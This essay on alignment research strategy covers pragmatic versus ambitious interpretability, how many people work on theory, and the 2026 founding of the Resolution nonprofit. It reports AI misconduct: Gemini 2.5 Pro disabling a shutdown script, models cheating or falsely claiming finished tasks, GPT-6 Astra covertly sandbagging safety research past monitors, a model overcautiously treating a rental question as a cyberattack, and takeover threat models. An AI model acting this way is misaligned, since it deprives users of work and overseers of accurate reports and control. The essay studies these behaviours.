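The team recommends choosing a "North Star", a goal that would help, and a "proxy task" that researchers can attempt now and that tracks progress toward the goal. In the Sonnet case, the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently during tests, and the proxy task is to suppress the behaviour in a model that already shows it. The team says researchers can still follow their curiosity, but should set a time limit, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that confirms what they think they have found. If there is no such task, they should normally drop the project or extend it once.

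They should also try easy methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and saw that it was confused about whether to finish its work or allow the shutdown. A clearer instruction solved the problem, so the team didn't need to examine the model's internals.

The team put a lot of weight on AGI arriving within two to five years, but said that tighter feedback would matter even if AGI were 20 years away. It believed that long-term progress usually comes in shorter steps, and that researchers who get feedback make faster progress for the same effort. The team therefore treated the speed of feedback separately from the time left before AGI, which MIRI and Open Philanthropy mostly did not do in their explanations.

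The team was also motivated by disappointing progress towards full understanding, both its own and other people's, and by newer models starting to show behaviour worth studying, including signs of scheming and cheating. It denied that it had to prove its usefulness to Google, though a company's employees would probably deny this even if it were true. It also pointed out, correctly, that people outside the AI companies had recommended much the same approach.

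The team expected some readers to object that basic science produces the biggest discoveries and that two-week limits might stifle it, and thought this might be true. Its members disagreed about how much priority curiosity-driven work should have, but agreed that part of the field should keep doing it. They thought too many researchers were already doing it, though, because they enjoyed it. Lindsey's group departed from the team's method. It tended to explore freely until it understood what was happening, and used practical tasks mainly to confirm the result at the end.

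### The reply from OpenAI

Four days later Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was writing personally, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compared less ambitious methods to finding a bug by adding lines that print what a program is doing. Each attempt gives a small, possibly misleading clue, whereas a proper debugging tool may show at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao also expected AGI to look very different from current models. A method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning, but people who understand why it works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

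Gao agreed that good feedback is essential and claimed that the ambitious programme has it. Researchers can describe in words when a feature should be active, replace its real activity with what their description predicts, and measure how much worse the model performs. They can also test whether a small circuit is responsible for a behaviour by switching off the rest of the network and checking whether the behaviour remains. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker tests and try to make them gradually stricter.

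Researchers have made progress in explaining model behaviours with fewer parts. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words, each of which has 64 channels. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is less fair because the group trained new models to be easier to understand instead of explaining existing ones. Gao next hopes to produce a fully understandable equivalent of GPT-1, a model from 2018.

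Both sides therefore have measurements, but they disagree about whether doing well on them would help. Gao's tests check directly whether an explanation is right, but only on models far smaller than the ones that matter. DeepMind's tasks use modern models, but a method can pass one without anyone understanding why.

One reader told Gao that full understanding was unattainable. A powerful model contains a vast amount of detail about the world, and nobody could rule out a hidden structure that makes an explanation wrong. Networks can also compensate for damage, so when a researcher switches off one part, another may take over its job. The reader saw no reason to call the aim ambitious if it was only an explanation somewhat more reliable than DeepMind's. Another reader defended the ambition, pointing out that if developers use a model's internal signals to correct it, they encourage the model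 to hide those signals. A deeper understanding might be harder to hide from, and AI could eventually do much of the work.

In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo objected that a generation of safety researchers had become "marginalist", looking for small reductions in risk and no longer hoping to solve the problem. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a summary of Ngo's 2026 history of the field, reports Ngo's view that science advances when people develop new concepts that join into a new way of describing the subject; few two-week projects could produce such concepts.

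Someone replied to Ngo's comment that nearly all progress comes from small steps, and that some people honestly believe small steps can greatly reduce the risk from AI. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that because interpretability takes extra effort, and DeepMind's rules require it to beat methods that take less, the projects that survive may be the ones that scored well rather than the ones that taught anyone something.

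Nanda has not softened his view. He thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview with him. The rest of the field had largely not followed him by the end of 2025. Arb Research estimates that 100 to 200 people work on reverse engineering and 50 to 100 on sparse features, compared with 30 to 60 on the pragmatic approach, although some people may be counted in more than one group.

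### How many people work on theory

The same 2025 review divides research across the whole field into 74 agendas and estimates the full-time staff for most of them. Those estimates total between about 1,140 and 2,870 people.

| Review's heading | Agendas | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety (mostly training and testing models from outside) | 25 | 311 to 915 |
| White-box safety (looking inside models) | 14 | 384 to 934 |
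| Evaluations | 12 | 361 to 690 |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 12 to 115 |
| Making AI solve the problem | 5 | 20 to 80 |
| Several AIs or several groups of people | 6 | 40 to 65 |
| Theory | 9 | 14 to 73 |

Under the review's headings, about 1% to 3% of the people work on theory. But the review puts some theoretical research under other headings. The safety by construction heading includes AI with a mathematical guarantee, and 10 to 100 people work on that alone. The heading for work on several AIs includes a game theory agenda with about 10 people.

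A broader count of theory could include research like Timaeus's on how networks develop during training, the geometry of what models represent, methods that stop an AI from pursuing a goal too hard, and conceptual questions about whose values AI should follow. Most of these areas combine theory with experiments.

| What counts as theory | Staff | Share of everyone | Share without evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
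| The heading "Theory" | 14 to 73 | 1% to 3% | 2% to 3% |
| Also safety by construction and game theory | 36 to 198 | 3% to 7% | 5% to 9% |
| Also the mixed agendas | 86 to 388 | 8% to 14% | 11% to 18% |

The last column leaves out evaluations because many of them measure what a model can do, not whether it pursues the right goals. The percentages compare low estimates with low and high with high. Combining the highest estimates for the broadest definition of theory with the lowest for everything else could give 27%, while the opposite choices give 0.5%.

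The totals also have gaps. The review gives no number for agent foundations, the best-known theoretical agenda, or for debate. If, for illustration, 30 people worked on agent foundations, the narrowest share would be about 4%. The totals leave out a larger group, the people adjusting models during and after training. The review guesses that there are more than 500 of them, and including them would reduce every share by between 15% and 30%. The totals also treat an entry of "100+" as exactly 100, and the same person can appear under several headings.

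Theory's share is larger when measured by papers. The review lists 772 papers under these agendas, 65 of them (about 8%) under theory. On the broadest definition of theory, the share is about 21%. Even a tiny agenda gets a few papers in such a list, and some theorists probably work part-time or without a salary.

The review also labels most agendas by how bad a case they are meant to handle. All nine theory agendas are meant for a pessimistic or worst case, while 16 of the 25 black-box agendas are meant for an average one. Researchers may therefore be choosing between theory and experiments based on how hard they think alignment will be, and a funder who expects an average case has a reason unrelated to speed to pay for experiments.

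Nobody can do the same calculation for grants, because Coefficient Giving's chief executive did not break down by type of work the $157 million that the organization gave to technical safety research in 2025. Its 2026 grant to Resolution is worth up to $160 million, so one award could change theory's share of the money far more than its share of the people.

### Wentworth's streetlight

John Wentworth, who works on a theory of how different minds come to use similar concepts, thinks the field's division is a symptom of failure. His *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) compares alignment researchers to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

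Wentworth's main explanation is a selection effect that can occur even if everyone is sensible and honest. Suppose one newcomer spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem Christiano's team posed, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Another spends the same months on debate and produces modest results. Funders can see his results but can hardly measure whether they matter, so they keep funding him, and over the years the field fills up with people like him.

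Wentworth applied the same idea to the companies, arguing that a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI will listen to several safety thinkers and adopt the theory easiest to reconcile with racing. He also thought that many researchers glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to start, and go back to something easier without quite noticing. As a remedy, he proposed recruiting people with about the technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past a doctorate and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing one.

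He took it as given that most of the field is looking in the wrong place, linking to other essays instead of arguing for it, so his model explains how the situation could have come about but is weak evidence that it did. The model also doesn't fit every case. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave MIRI $14.6 million for research that its advisers doubted and that few outsiders could judge.

A later reviewer of the essay answered that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems that people can make progress on. Replying to *The Field of AI Alignment*, Gao drew a comparison with the history of AI, where language experts used to dismiss neural networks as shallow imitation and insist that real understanding needed something else, yet making those networks larger led to great progress. Wentworth replied that the trouble in alignment is that the bad research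 is the most popular, not that there is too much of it. Gao pointed out that the best ideas in AI had been unpopular too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and almost nobody noticed an important early paper on how models improve with size.

They found some common ground on interpretability, which Wentworth doesn't count as streetlighting. He thought it might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if there were about ten times as much time as seemed to be left. This objection about time would apply equally to most theory.

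Another commenter objected to Wentworth's examples, saying that the known theoretical arguments against debate and eliciting latent knowledge are not proofs of impossibility, and that people may have given up at the first obstacle. Later work on debate supported this commenter. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues used a proof to get past the obstacle Barnes had described. Debate, Wentworth's example of easy, visible work, therefore contained a hard theoretical problem that some people were working on.

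One commenter turned the criticism on theory, arguing that it lacks any reliable sign that it is heading towards something useful. The commenter quoted the AI researcher Conor Leahy's view that people reason badly over long chains of abstraction without regular contact with reality. Another replied that Wentworth's theory does have some contact with reality, citing an experiment in which different models represented even unfamiliar data in similar ways. The first commenter doubted that advanced AI would use such shared concepts consistently enough for anyone to rely on them.

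A researcher whom MIRI had once supported offered a different explanation for the shortage of theory. MIRI had promoted agent foundations, so when it gave up, many people concluded that the approach was hopeless. The researcher thought MIRI's failure was weaker evidence against the approach than people assumed, because MIRI had its own faults, including too little interest in earlier research. If so, the field's preference for experiments came partly from MIRI's reputation.

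One reader pointed out that Einstein needed about ten years to get from the beginnings of an idea to a result. Another agreed that good early work may look like nothing for years and noted that this makes it hard to decide whom to fund and to defend the decision, but had no solution. Funders have since found partial solutions, such as the theoretical computer scientists who advise the British institute and Open Philanthropy's planning grants of three or six months, though neither would help someone who needed ten years very much.

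## 2026: A $160 million grant for theory and AI-assisted research

In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, who was leaving the UK AI Security Institute, started a nonprofit for alignment theory. Some of the institute's alignment team joined him, as did researchers from Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to neural networks. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive in two or three years. That would normally be a reason to avoid theory, but he plans to have AI systems do much of the work. In July the founders announced a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, 2026).

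### The organisation and its money

The founders first called the nonprofit Sequent. Two weeks later they found that a formal verification startup had just taken the name, so they switched to Resolution, after a method of generating proofs in logic. Daniel Murfet, the head of research at Timaeus, had already given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. The founders want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and a large office in Berkeley. Resolution could then be as large as the whole "Theory" category in Arb Research's 2025 review.

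Research directors will run their own areas with a lot of freedom and report to Irving. The first areas are learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, agent foundations, philosophy and "personas", the linked character traits that models pick up in training. Agent foundations is again a research area at a large organisation, two years after MIRI parted with its own team. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't know which area will work and doesn't need all of them to.

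The founders of Resolution wanted one large organisation because AI companies may demand expensive security before they share unreleased models, and because AI-assisted research uses a lot of computing power. They also expect the research areas to complement each other. For example, learning theory might show when a small change in training has the largest effect on a model's behaviour, and scalable oversight might show which behaviour to aim for.

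Even without the $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, the grant reaches the $100 million to $150 million that the founders first hoped to raise. Resolution plans to pay salaries well above those at universities and nonprofits. It will also buy AI computing time for mathematical reasoning and chips for small and medium-sized experiments, but it won't do large training runs. It will give a small part of the money to other groups as grants.

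### A different way of giving money

| | Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | Alignment Project | Resolution grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $40 million planned | £27 million (about $36 million) | $108 million, plus up to $52 million |
| Size of one award | Mostly $50,000 to $5 million | £50,000 to £1 million | The whole sum |
| Who chose the topics | The funder, in 21 areas | The institute | Resolution's research directors |
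| Time to a decision | About two months, as a target | Nearly seven months from opening | Six weeks from the first conversation |

Six weeks before the July announcement, the organisation had not yet publicly launched, so the talks began before outsiders knew about it. MATS's fellowship listing *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes such work as part of the job, saying that junior grantmakers on the team may help scope projects that Coefficient Giving itself initiates, including the founding of new organisations.

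The $160 million maximum is slightly more than Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants in all of 2025, although Resolution will presumably spend it over several years. It is also about 11 times what MIRI received in its four grants from 2016 to 2020. Redwood Research, known for control experiments, runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

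Berger's comment was about the size of the grant, so we have to infer some of the funder's reasons. In 2025 its staff had wanted a strong research record from anyone proposing a new approach to superintelligence. Irving had one, having worked on training from human feedback at OpenAI and DeepMind and led the first teams building large language models at DeepMind. The staff had also worried that they could not tell good theoretical proposals from bad ones. By funding Resolution, they had to judge only its leaders, who will judge the individual projects.

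The 2025 call gave three reasons for funding slow basic research. By the summer of 2026, only one of them, the prospect of help from AI assistants, had become more plausible. Resolution's whole plan depends on that help.

### The argument for Resolution

The founders' case has four steps.

1. Superintelligence may arrive in a few years, and the AI companies' experiments will probably not justify confidence in its safety before someone trains it.
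2. Theory can describe systems that don't exist yet, and gives researchers a way to reject bad ideas that doesn't rely on current models.
3. AI can now do serious mathematics and run experiments, so theory no longer has to be slow.
4. A large organisation should therefore pursue many theoretical approaches at once, and publish the obstacles it finds if none of them works.

Irving and Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, have disagreed about the first step since they worked together at OpenAI. Around 2018, Amodei sketched on a blackboard the idea that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew. Irving expected a sharp change somewhere between human-level and superhuman ability, and all the evidence comes from before that point.

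One of Irving's reasons is his experience with Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still gave decent answers to questions but readily wrote horrible racist poems. Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving for 80,000 Hours, suggested that a more capable model would also avoid racism in its poems. Irving agreed that better models might generalise better, but thought developers relied on this too much. As a recent example, he said that Anthropic's Claude Fable had treated a question about his rental contract as a possible cyberattack.

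These stories show that models can generalise badly, but the developers could see the failures and correct them, so they are weaker evidence that errors will be invisible in a superhuman model. Irving gives a better example of that problem. A Go program that trains long enough against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat only that opponent and becomes worse at Go. A superhuman model with human judges could do the same, and the judges would be too weak to notice that it had got worse. Irving still thinks the companies' mixture of methods could work, but he says nobody has a strong argument that it will.

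He also thinks the companies do so little theory because their staff have seen experiments succeed for years, first in making models more capable and then in making current models safer, and each success encourages them to run more. If so, fast feedback has shaped the companies' taste in research as well as their plans, and researchers who get results every week may stop considering questions that take longer to answer.

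Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the launch sympathetically. In *Import AI 461*, he argued that surprising failures in today's models are more or less acceptable because the industry has learned to monitor them, but that developers will need better methods before AI systems begin to build large parts of their successors without people.

### A second filter

An AI that generates research ideas will generate many bad ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 out of 1,000 ideas would work on a superintelligence. All 10 pass experiments on current models, but 99 of the 990 bad ones also pass, so only 9% of the surviving ideas are good. If researchers then use theory as an independent check that rejects nine out of ten of the remaining bad ideas and none of the good ones, the share of good ones rises to about 50%.

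Resolution's founders make the same point more boldly, writing that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". They don't derive the ratio, and it can't hold in general, because a proof about the wrong problem is worth very little. In the invented example, the second filter also helps only if theory and experiments let different bad ideas through.

The founders' best evidence that the two filters differ comes from debate. Experiments with human debaters revealed the obstacle Barnes described, an argument so complicated that neither debater can find its flaw. Today's language models can hardly reproduce it because their accuracy drops sharply after a couple of rounds of argument, so researchers who tested debate only on these models could easily miss it. But the problem is easy to describe on paper, and researchers can check any new scheme against it before they train anything.

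Researchers found this problem through experiments and generalized it with theory. That supports the founders' wish to combine the two more than it supports theory alone. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the problem still has no good solution. Even the prover-estimator protocol, which he helped design, works only for some arguments.

### What a proof checker checks

Irving thinks AI may speed up theory more than experiments because AI is easiest to train on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and computers can check proofs. Researchers can then give a system hundreds of possible theorems and have it prove them, refute them or look for counterexamples. When the founders launched the nonprofit, their main example was an AI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture.

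The examples have since become much stronger. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, as Sophie Huiberts described in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). The conjecture held that a short path along the edges joins any two corners of a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. The disproof passed Lean, a program that checks that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows by fixed rules of logic.

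In such a case, people only have to trust Lean and check that the statement means what they intended, which Lean cannot do for them. They don't have to trust the AI or even understand how it found the proof. Checking the statement is easy for the Hirsch conjecture, since mathematicians agree about what a corner, an edge and a path are.

The gap between a mathematical statement and the real world matters more in physics. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), though the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes who deserves the credit. The proof settles a question about the equations, but real water never moves infinitely fast. Water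 consists of molecules and the equations treat it as continuous, so they would stop describing it well before the speeds became infinite.

A theorem about alignment has the same limit, and there aren't two centuries of experiments to show when its equations apply. Suppose Lean accepts a proof that an honest AI always wins a certain kind of debate, given stated rules and assumptions about what the debaters can compute. The proof would not show whether a real neural network satisfies those assumptions, whether training would lead it to the winning strategy, or whether the formal definition of honesty misses an important kind of deception.

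Checking proofs in Lean would still catch real mistakes, such as the error in the first version of the prover-estimator theorem, but it would not show how often arguments in real research meet the theorem's conditions. The founders accept this. They expect their theories to be simplified models, so an experiment could always add to the confidence that a formal proof provides.

### Choosing the definitions

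The founders also say that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and that the best human researchers still do this better than AI. Human mathematicians may therefore become the slowest part of an otherwise nearly instant process.

The worked example, which uses invented numbers and has a theoretical attempt taking 18 months, can show how much this matters. Suppose the chances of success stay the same and AI now does the proofs in almost no time, but people still need either 12 or 6 months to find the right definitions.

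| Months left | No AI help, 18 months per attempt | AI proofs, 12 months for definitions | AI proofs, 6 months for definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24% | 41% | 61% |
| 36 | 41% | 53% | 71% |

AI help improves the theorists' chances in every case, but how much depends on the part of the work that the AI isn't doing.

Irving hopes the definitions will turn out to be fairly simple. He points out that few people have tried to find them, and that physicists can describe a steel beam without describing its atoms. Alignment theorists might likewise describe a model as something that reasons quickly with a large collection of rules of thumb, without describing its network in detail. He thinks such a theory could make progress in six months or a year. If it needs decades of deep mathematics, he expects things to go very badly.

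Irving would like to start with a simple mathematical picture of how companies train models. A company trains a model on existing text, has it write new data, trains it on that data and repeats the process. A good picture would reproduce some strange experimental results. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code may also start to praise dictators, and a model that prefers owls can pass this preference to another model through lists of unrelated numbers. Irving suspects that both happen because traits are linked inside a model, so training that changes one changes others. A theory of these links might show which training methods preserve good traits as the model becomes more capable.

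This programme has quick tests that MIRI's theory lacked in 2016. If a theory doesn't reproduce the owl result, the theorist can find out in days and change it. Passing the test wouldn't show that the theory holds for a superintelligence.

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues that experiments are the most obvious fit for AI agents, and that conceptual research is harder to automate because nothing reliably shows what counts as progress. This is nearly the opposite of Irving's conclusion about which research AI can speed up, but the two disagree less than it seems. Irving is talking mostly about proofs, while Cotton-Barratt is talking about deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, which is close to what Irving calls definitions.

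Cotton-Barratt also counts designing tests and benchmarks as conceptual work. Even if an AI runs thousands of experiments, someone still has to choose a good measure, so the shortage of good definitions affects experimenters too. He argues that funding work to speed up automated experiments is not a priority, because the skills involved are much the same as those for making AI more capable, and companies will develop them anyway. He thinks speeding up conceptual research would probably do more good, though the skills it requires could also contribute to dangerous technologies. A funder who accepts this has a reason to pay for theory even if experiments are easier to automate.

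### Errors that look like success

Irving also helped write one of the most detailed criticisms of the kind of research he is now starting. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that even if the AI systems doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it, people could end up with a convincing but badly wrong assessment that the next model is safe. Jacob Pfau, another founder of Resolution, is a co-author.

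Their argument begins with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Nobody can safely release a superintelligence to see whether it attacks people, so researchers test something else, such as its honesty in invented situations. They must then judge how much evidence the result gives about the real danger. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and later experiments corrected them, but an alignment researcher who makes a comparable mistake may not get another chance.

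The evidence also has to be put together, and this can go wrong even if every paper is correct. Suppose ten papers each halve the odds that a model is secretly pursuing its own goals, starting from even odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on one theory of how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong the papers show nothing. The probability is then about 5%, or 50 times higher. (The numbers are invented; the example of ten papers with a shared assumption comes from Bowkis and colleagues.)

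People make mistakes like these too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find. Training rewards an AI for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are the ones people miss. Copies of one model share their blind spots. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model being tested see what the test is for. Current models already misrepresent their work when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished.

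As AI does more of the research, people will mostly read its results and decide which projects get more resources. Bowkis and colleagues compare this to a funding body judging what came out of a grant. Open Philanthropy found it hard to judge research in 2016, when it was assessing MIRI's agenda alone. An organisation with thousands of AIs doing research would have far more work to judge and less time for each piece.

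Irving used an example to explain why the problem is worse for alignment than for making AI more capable. In his example, flawed supervision makes 20% of new models less capable than intended and 20% misaligned. Developers can notice that a model is less capable and try again, as DeepMind did when AlphaGo, which had seemed superhuman when playing against itself, lost badly to a person. But a misaligned superintelligent model would take over, and nobody could try again. With a 20% risk each time, developers would have only about a one-in-three chance of building five superintelligent models without a takeover.

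The founders of Resolution cite this criticism in their launch post and say they are not confident that automation will work in time. They plan to have models from different companies check each other's work, which should reduce shared blind spots, and to rely heavily on experienced people to choose directions. Theory also helps with part of the problem, because a deduced conclusion is true whenever all the steps are true, and nobody has to weigh one paper against another. But the judgement that a real model matches the theorem's assumptions is still uncertain, and this is the sort of judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

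They suggest some ways to find out how serious the problem is. Researchers could give non-experts AI help with questions that experts can answer, similar to the sandwiching Cotra proposed in 2021. They could ask AI systems to complete research projects that people have already finished but the systems have not read about. One team could also have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them. These tests are experiments with quick results, so an organisation that favours theory still needs experiments to learn whether it can trust the theoretical work its AI systems produce.

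### An AI that quietly does less

Bowkis and colleagues set sabotage aside, but OpenAI reported something close to it in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as capabilities research and about 10% when it was described as safety research.

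The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. Some involved teaching models to evade monitoring, for example, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The worry is that the model acted covertly and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had essentially no such gap. The gap in GPT-6 Astra grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

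These were coding tasks, so the result may not carry over to mathematics. A proof checker would give some protection, since a lazy or dishonest AI can't get a false proof past it, but it wouldn't help if the AI didn't look hard for a counterexample. If Resolution asks an AI to find a flaw in a new training scheme and it reports none, the scheme might be sound, or the AI might have stopped early. Missing a flaw this way would be especially harmful to Resolution, which considers obstacles as valuable as successes. The researchers could plant known flaws and count how many the AI finds, though an AI that recognises such tests might try harder on them.

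### Is there enough time?

Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection in a 90-minute debate with Irving at the ILIAD III conference in August, the text of which a forum user, gustaf (2026), published in *Transcript*. Early on, Yudkowsky said he expected that current human institutions, or anything close to them, would be unable to align a superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

MIRI's leaders stopped supporting agent foundations in 2024 because they thought too little time was left, although their researchers' median estimate had put human-level AI nine years away. Irving expects far more powerful AI much sooner, yet he is spending much more on theory because he thinks theorists can now work faster. This is the clearest case in which shorter feedback has led someone who thinks little time is left to choose theory.

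He doesn't think the odds are good, though he sees a few hopeful signs. He would like more time and thinks AI companies should slow down now. Governments that wanted a slowdown would need evidence of danger, which is one reason the founders didn't join an AI company. They say they "might need to yell" if they find only obstacles. Irving now thinks the organisation should publish obstacles as it finds them. He notes that complexity theorists already celebrate proofs that a whole family of methods cannot settle their most famous open question.

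Irving does not plan to put everything into the most promising approach if time gets even shorter. He argues that adding computing power to one area helps less and less, so some of it will always do more good elsewhere. He also expects that a week before somebody trains a superintelligence, people will still be arguing about when it will arrive, so nobody will know when to switch to a single approach.

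### More money for theory

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), in Cambridge, Massachusetts, now has a large plan similar to Resolution. It also aims to define safety precisely and develop mechanisms that provably meet those definitions. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded it with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left a safety team at OpenAI to do so. Goldwasser also advises the Alignment Project. The founders plan to use AI at every stage, from suggesting ideas to checking proofs.

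RESI's founders take cryptography as their model. People used to invent codes, watch others break them and patch the holes, until researchers defined what it means for a code to be secure and built systems that met the definition under stated assumptions. Many of those systems have withstood decades of attack. The founders also say that definitions and mechanisms develop together, so a theorist doesn't have to finish one before starting the other. This is encouraging about the speed of definitional work, but cryptographers had an easier target, because nobody has yet defined what a superintelligence must not do as exactly as cryptographers can define what an eavesdropper must not learn. The founders answer the question of whether their approach is fast enough by saying that it has to be.

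ARC and Simplex, another research group, are also growing, according to Resolution's founders. When OpenAI contributed to the Alignment Project, it said that outside researchers should do foundational and conceptual work that is "uncorrelated" with its own, because nobody knows which approaches will last as AI improves. This seems consistent with the views of Bowkis and colleagues, since projects within one company can easily share a mistake.

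Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. The founders hope to raise at least ten times as much if they can show that many AI-assisted projects succeed at the same time, and they mention the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's stock-market listing as possible sources. Stan estimates the next wave of money at $40 billion a year and says it depends on two listings. Anthropic filed to go public in October, and Fortune reported that month that each of its seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Some theorists who want the freedom to criticise AI companies may soon be funded by money from those companies' shares.
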